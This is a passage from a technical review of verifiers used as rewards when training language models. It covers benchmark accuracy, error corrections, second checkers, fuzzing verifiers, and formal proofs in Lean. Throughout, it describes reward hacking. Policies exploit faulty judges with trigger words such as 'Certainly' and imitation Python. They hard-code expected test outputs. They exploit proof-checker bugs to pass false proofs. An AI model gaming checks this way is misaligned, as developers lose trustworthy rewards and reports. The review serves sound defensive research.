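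The software that runs a model as an agent also affects the score. Claude Opus 4.8's J rose from 0.54 to 0.66 when it ran in Claude Code instead of the common set-up, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.53 to 0.26 in Codex. The set-ups also differed in their reasoning settings, and Yin and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so small differences in rank mean little.

### Does a better score make a better reward?

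Yan and colleagues tested this directly in mathematics by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, using five verifiers with different VerifyBench scores: Math-Verify (67%) and four model judges. Gupta and Joshi take their 81% and 92% figures for judge accuracy from this experiment. Two of the judges, gpt-oss-20b (95%) and Qwen3-4B (92%), improved the policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, the other two, Qwen3-1.7B (81%) and Llama-3.2-3B (61%), made it worse.

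This is some evidence that the benchmark is useful, though it comes from one small policy and leaves a gap between 81% and 92%. But the score alone is not enough. Qwen3-1.7B's 81% corresponds to a J of about 0.62, so the policy should have improved if the errors had been random. Either the errors followed a pattern that the policy could exploit, or the judge was less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's.

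A much more accurate verifier can also improve the trained model only slightly. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide whether a final answer matches a reference. They generated 191,600 answers with 19 models, and people checked every label in the two sets used for evaluation. All versions of xVerify were more than 95% accurate on those sets. On VerifyBench, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 92%, compared with 67% for Math-Verify. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

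One likely reason is that the policy adapted to the weaker verifier. It learned to put its final answer in the marked box that Math-Verify reads, which avoids many of the wrongful rejections that lower Math-Verify's benchmark score. The benchmark's answers came from models that had not adapted to Math-Verify. Math-Verify also loses most of its points on multiple-choice and free-text answers, which matter little when the training problems have numeric answers.

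Gupta and Joshi conclude that accuracy on a fixed set only coarsely predicts the direction of training. In one of their other examples, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a benchmark than specialised reward models but trained better policies. In another, a process reward model withstood attacks before training, but a policy still learned to exploit it.

The evidence for all of this is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen models have memorized some popular mathematics problems, which could distort many of the results in the same way. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification for long agent tasks, although the Dockerless experiment on software patches is a step toward one.

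### What to report and what to build

Studies of verifiers in training are hard to compare partly because they describe the verifier in too little detail. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol, which the table condenses:

| Subject | What to report | One reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Version, settings and coverage; separately, the grader for the final scores | Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct answers in altered form |
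| Its errors | Both error rates with margins, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training; results of deliberate attacks | The rates can change during training |
| Training | Clean reward beside the training reward; best and final scores; pass@k; repeated runs | A rising reward can hide falling accuracy |
| Evaluation | Several model families; random and format-only rewards; problems newer than the models | A model may remember older problems |
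| Rewards without an answer key | Accuracy of the rewards as well as of the substitute key | The two can differ greatly |
| Data | An audit of the labels; the verdicts and code | Others can then find the errors |

The accuracy of an answer key and the accuracy of the rewards based on it can differ widely. One training method uses the policy's most common answer as the key. At the start of one run, only 37% of the keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. When the key was wrong, most wrong answers still differed from it, so they correctly received no reward.

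The most useful part of the protocol is measuring the verifier's errors on the policy's own answers. This requires a more reliable check than the verifier, but only for a sample. A sample of 400 wrong programs is enough to estimate an FPR of 20% to within about 4 points, so the check can be slow or done by human reviewers. A sample of that size would miss a rare loophole, so the protocol also includes deliberate attacks. For code, researchers should also report the version of the test suite and how often rerunning the tests changes a program's result.

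A good benchmark for code verifiers could start from VerifierBench's mix of valid alternatives, ordinary errors and attacks. It would report TPR and FPR separately, so that developers could calculate precision for their own share of faulty code. It would need many more wrong programs, since a verifier that accepts none of 300 wrong programs has only shown that its FPR is probably below 1%. Most of the wrong programs should be real submissions from recent models, and the benchmark should add new ones regularly while keeping some old ones for comparison. Zhao and colleagues, who changed judges' verdicts by adding notes to the prompt, recommend reporting a judge's sensitivity to such changes alongside its accuracy.

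People could find wrong labels by examining the programs on which strong judges disagree with the tests, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, because judges and tests can miss the same fault. The benchmark's developers should also train policies from at least two model families, using several of the verifiers as rewards, and publish the clean reward. Yan and colleagues did part of this for mathematics. For code, the closest equivalent is Plesner and colleagues' experiment, which compared only two judges.

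## What makes checking more reliable?

A developer who knows what errors a verifier makes can adjust training to account for them, add a second checker, or repair the verifier. Adjusting training works best when the errors are random. If the model being trained can exploit an error, the developer usually has to repair the verifier or use a stricter kind of check. The strictest is a machine-checked proof, which until recently cost too much for most software.

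### Correcting for known error rates

If a verifier's errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, arithmetic can undo their average effect on the reward. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. In their main experiment, the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, so its J is 0.7. The *backward correction* replaces each reward r, which is 1 or 0, with

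$$\hat r = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

An accepted answer then gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. The *forward correction* weights each accepted answer by the false negative rate, 0.2, and each rejected one by that rate minus 1, or −0.8. It doesn't need the false positive rate, which is often harder to estimate.

| | Average for correct answers | Average for wrong answers |
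|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected reward | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward correction | 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 | 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 | 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 |

The backward correction restores the averages that a perfect verifier would give. With the forward correction, correct answers have no effect on the policy on average, but training makes wrong answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely.

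Ordinary GRPO would cancel both corrections, because its advantage formula removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. For example, if only one answer in a group of four is accepted, its advantage is +1.73 whether its reward is 1 or 1.29. Cai and colleagues therefore don't divide by the group's standard deviation, and in the forward version they also don't subtract the group's average reward.

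Both corrections brought results on six mathematics benchmarks close to those of clean training when the errors were random. They also prevented the damage outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B lost 30 points on a set of science questions after uncorrected training, but stayed within half a point of its original score with either correction.

It is less clear why the corrections help. When J is positive, the average update points in the right direction even with random errors. The backward correction only makes that update larger, and Egashira and colleagues describe it as effectively a change in learning rate. The corrected runs also normalise rewards differently from ordinary GRPO, which could explain part of the gain.

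Cai and colleagues also tested errors that followed a pattern. Their verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in common formats but 45% in others, such as decimals, and it accepted 20% of wrong answers. Training without correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. This is encouraging, but only the rejections followed a pattern, and in the arithmetic experiments patterned rejections usually did less lasting harm than patterned acceptances.

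Neither correction can fix the reward for a wrong program that the verifier consistently accepts, because both use only the verdict. If a judge accepts every meeting-room program that mishandles a booking inside another, each one receives 1.29, the same as a correct program. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains when errors depend on an answer's style, and they also recommend making the verifier more robust.

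### Sending doubtful cases to a second checker

The forward correction requires an estimate of the false negative rate. In mathematics, Cai and colleagues estimate it by having TinyV, a small model judge, check a random tenth of the answers that simple rules reject. Suppose the rules accept 300 of 1,000 answers. TinyV checks 70 of the 700 rejected answers and accepts 14, which suggests that about 140 of the 700 were correct. The estimated false negative rate is then 140/(300 + 140), or 32%. The 14 answers that TinyV accepts also receive a reward.

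Such errors are common. Cai and colleagues cite a finding by TinyV's developers that more than 38% of the answers rejected by rules in one mathematics dataset were correct. The table shows average scores on the six benchmarks, this time with the rules' natural errors:

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
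| Rules | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Model judge alone | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Rules and second checker | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Rules, second checker and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

Without the correction, the second checker lowered the average for three of the four models. One possible reason is that rejected answers are chosen at random for a second look, so two equally correct answers in a group can earn different rewards. TinyV may also accept some wrong answers. With the forward correction, the models scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the rules alone, but two of them showed no gain when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. One run needed only about 8,000 calls to TinyV, or one for every 11 answers.

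A second checker can also re-examine acceptances, which makes more sense for weak test suites. Suppose the second checker has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, its errors are independent of the first checker's, and it examines every doubtful case. If 10% of the answers are correct, the effects are:

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 87% |
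| Strict rules, with a second look at rejections | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 48% |
| Weak tests | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 36% |
| Weak tests, with a second look at acceptances | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 82% |

Rechecking rejected programs raises J, which helps in training if the errors are random, but it lowers precision. Rechecking accepted programs more than doubles precision and hardly changes J, so it suits a developer deciding whether to use a program. The benefit is smaller if both checkers miss the same faults.

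### Attacking the verifier before training

Programmers often look for bugs by *fuzzing*, or running a program on many generated inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies this to verifiers, using wrong answers as inputs to look for silent false positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer and nothing signals a problem.

The method starts with a few tasks and generates wrong answers of known kinds. For code, these include programs that contain the expected outputs of the visible tests, print the right text without returning it, or fail on unusual inputs. Each answer goes to two verifiers, one with deliberate faults and one that is stricter. Any answer the faulty verifier accepts and the stricter one rejects points to a flaw that needs fixing.

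The faulty code verifier accepted about 55 of every 100 wrong programs. Ignoring printed text reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. The zero is not very surprising, because Ray designed the strict verifier to catch the kinds of mistake the fuzzer generates.

Ray also tested existing tools. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong. All ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer, so another verifier might reasonably accept them. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full set, while Math-Verify could read 90. The tool jsonschema, which checks the format of structured data, accepted none of 80 wrong answers because it could not read any of them. A low false positive rate is therefore of little use to a developer who doesn't also know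 how many answers the verifier could read.

Fuzzing takes much less computing power than a training run, and Ray's experiments ran on an ordinary computer. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search through a fixed pool of answers found one that fooled the faulty mathematics verifier within two attempts. The experiments were small, however, and Ray did not train a language model.

A fuzzer also finds only the kinds of mistake its designer thought to include. Few designers would have thought of the refusals that the judge accepted in the essay-writing experiment. The fuzzer doesn't measure how often a policy would make a given mistake, which Lyu and colleagues found matters as much as how often the judge accepts it. A developer could partly solve both problems by adding the policy's own wrong answers to the test and repeating it as training continues.

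### Using a trusted check now and then

If a reliable check is too demanding to run on every answer, a developer can use it at some training steps and a less demanding verifier at the rest. Egashira and colleagues tried this in arithmetic experiments. In runs where accuracy would otherwise have plateaued, using the exact check at one step in ten was mostly enough to keep it rising, though more slowly than in clean training. In runs that would have collapsed, the same schedule only slightly delayed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact check at every second step.

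In most cases, the policy learned to keep exploiting the faulty verifier by combining the trigger, such as the word "Certainly", with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the policy learned arithmetic only at the steps with the exact check. If one step in ten uses the exact check, a run of 500 steps has only 50 such steps, but the developer still pays to generate answers at the other 450.

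A collapse is harder to prevent because answers containing the trigger are worse. The faulty verifier rewards the policy for writing imitation Python at nine out of every ten steps, which can outweigh what the policy learns at the tenth.

For code, the trusted check could be a large test suite or a human review of a few programs. Neither is as exact as a calculator, so the policy could still learn mistakes that both checks miss. A habit such as writing "Certainly" does little harm if it stays in the finished model, but text written to persuade a judge would be a more serious problem.

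### What a machine-checked proof contains

A formal proof can rule out a whole class of mistakes, including ones nobody thought to test for. It shows that a program meets its *specification*, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do for every permitted input.

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. An obvious specification is that the output must be in increasing order, allowing repeats. But an empty list is in order, so a function that always returns one would meet this specification. The table shows what three specifications accept for the input 3, 1, 3:

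| Output | In order | In order and the same length | In order, with each number as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| 0, 0, 0 | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| 1, 3 | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| 1, 3, 3 | accepted | accepted | accepted |

Only the last specification describes sorting. If x is the input and y the output, it is

$$y_i \le y_j \text{ whenever } i<j, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{count}(v,y)=\text{count}(v,x) \text{ for every number } v$$

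Suppose the program builds the output by inserting one number at a time into its proper place. The proof starts with the empty list, which is sorted and missing no numbers. It then shows that inserting a number into a sorted list keeps it sorted and adds exactly that number. By induction, the program is correct for lists of every length.

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because most of their attempts can be wrong without doing much harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Retrying is less reliable with an imperfect verifier, because a wrong answer may pass. If the proof checker has no bugs, every program it accepts meets its specification, even if the model that wrote it is weak. The drawback is false negatives, because the checker can't accept a correct program until somebody finds a proof.

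### From short exercises to 123 libraries

In 2025, models seldom found those proofs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 189 programming tasks in Lean, with a median program length of nine lines. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3, the best general model, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and a correct specification for 52.3%, but a valid proof for only 4.9%. The best model specialised in proofs reached 11.2%. Letting a model revise its proof up to 64 times using Lean's error messages raised the success rate to at most 20.1% and took much more computation.

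By October 2026, Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Such work has historically taken experts years. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

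The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used open-source software. Each already had small test programs that pass generated data to the library and check for crashes. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 of the programs' entry points would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a separate proof checker, confirmed the proofs.

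The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, so a compiler error can't invalidate them. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the library and wrote a new proof. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, which random tests would rarely provide.

This is a large advance on VERINA, but the specifications are of different kinds. VERINA's describe a program's full behaviour, which differs for every task. The specification here, "does not crash", is nearly the same for every library, and the existing tests showed how to run each one. An image decoder that returned the wrong picture without crashing would still meet it.

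The guarantees also cover only single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and running in a model of the Linux operating system. Most laptops and servers use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the machine code that runs on them, although repairs to the source code help users on any processor.

### Proofs for real bug fixes

A bug fix in a large project needs its own specification, but usually nobody has written one. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from each task's description, hidden tests and human fix.

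One task concerns a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, which cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's boundaries from a simplified set of points. The specification mainly requires that every point lie inside the plot's bounding box and that each side of the box touch a point. The first condition alone would allow an enormous box, just as requiring only that a sorting function's output be in order would allow an empty list.

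Verifying every function that a fix relies on would take too long, so the method replaces existing functions with *axioms*, or assumptions about what they return. In the Matplotlib task, one axiom is that a function, when told to keep all the points, returns exactly those points. The researchers tested each axiom on generated inputs. They also confirmed that the original faulty code did not meet the specification, and had models try to write wrong code that met it.

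They then gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8. The figures for formal specifications are averages over three verification tools:

| What the agent received | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a further check |
|---|---|---|
| The task description | 85.0% | 58.2% (audit) |
| A verification tool, for a specification it wrote itself | 84.8% | 84.7% (proof) |
| A correct formal specification | 95.1% | 94.2% (proof) |
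| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% (audit) |

In the audit, models looked for inputs on which the agent's patch behaved differently from the human fix. The audit overturned almost a third of the patches that had passed (26.8 percentage points of the original 85.0%). This is strong evidence that the tests miss faults, but it assumes that the human fix is always right. Some of the patches that behaved differently could be equally good solutions.

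Few patches failed the proof check, so Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes this gap. But they checked the two kinds of specification differently. The proof check tests whether the code meets the specification and whether the patch makes the same change as the proved code. A patch can pass it and still differ from the human fix wherever the specification allows either behaviour. This is especially likely when the agent wrote the specification, and in that case results on the hidden tests did not improve.

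A correct specification helped a great deal. Some of the improvement came from learning which functions to change, which alone raised the score on the hidden tests to 88.2%. The specification may also supply details that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's audit had found that many of the hidden tests require such details, and the researchers made sure that code meeting the specification would pass those tests. The English specification raised the test score at least as much as the formal ones, which suggests that the information mattered more than the notation.

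When the agent had to write a specification without seeing the human fix, only 56% of its attempts passed an audit by models. The most common fault was leaving out part of the required behaviour, which happened in 42.5% of specifications. Models usually described individual functions correctly but covered too few of them. A proof can then be valid for one function while another still contains the bug.

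Specifications failed the audit for 92% of the tasks that the agent did not solve and 51% of those it solved. Difficult tasks probably make both the specification and the patch harder to write, so the comparison doesn't show that better specifications would have let the agent solve the unsolved tasks. The effect of supplying a correct specification is better evidence that writing the specification is now the main obstacle.

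### Trusting the proof checker

A proof checker is software, so it can have bugs. Lean relies on a small *kernel* to check each step. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a fault, fixed in July 2026, that let a malicious program prove any statement, even a false one. The fault came to light through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with help from AI, according to the developers' account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report.

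*Lean 4.34.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) reports that in September Lean's developers fixed three more faults that could let false proofs through, all found by testing with AI. If a developer used a faulty proof checker to supply the reward, the model being trained could learn to exploit the fault, as it exploits an error-prone judge model.

Checking the same proof with kernels written independently in different languages reduces this risk, because the kernels are unlikely to share a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives this as one reason to trust proofs that are too long for people to read. But Kumar showed that this defence can fail, because one proof could exploit both the fault in Lean's kernel and a different fault in nanoda, an independent checker.

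Most of the proofs in SWE-Proof are about a version of the code in another language, and model auditors decide whether that version matches the patch that enters the project. The axioms also depend on testing. These gaps are smaller than the one an ordinary test suite leaves, but checking them still depends on tests and model judges.

### Does the specification describe what somebody wanted?

If a model misreads the meeting-room task and counts overlapping hours twice, it can make the same mistake in a specification as in its tests. It can then produce a valid proof that its program meets the specification, even though the program is wrong.

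Even with a proof, a person must therefore still check that the specification matches what they wanted, which may be easier than reading the code. In VERINA, the median specification has four lines and the median program nine, but the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program 38. Many users also can't read formal notation.

Concrete examples can help people check a specification. VERINA pairs each task with a median of 12 examples that a good specification must rule out, such as an output with one element missing. Someone who has never seen a formal specification can still recognise that sorting 3, 1, 3 should not produce an empty list. But examples, like tests, cover only the cases somebody thought of. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

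This kind of specification can't express some requirements. When Ma and colleagues applied their method to 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 22 failed with every verification tool because the change did not affect any behaviour that the specifications could describe. Most of these changes only renamed or moved code. The specifications also can't express many of the reasons maintainers gave for rejecting working patches, such as poor style or code that will be hard to change later.
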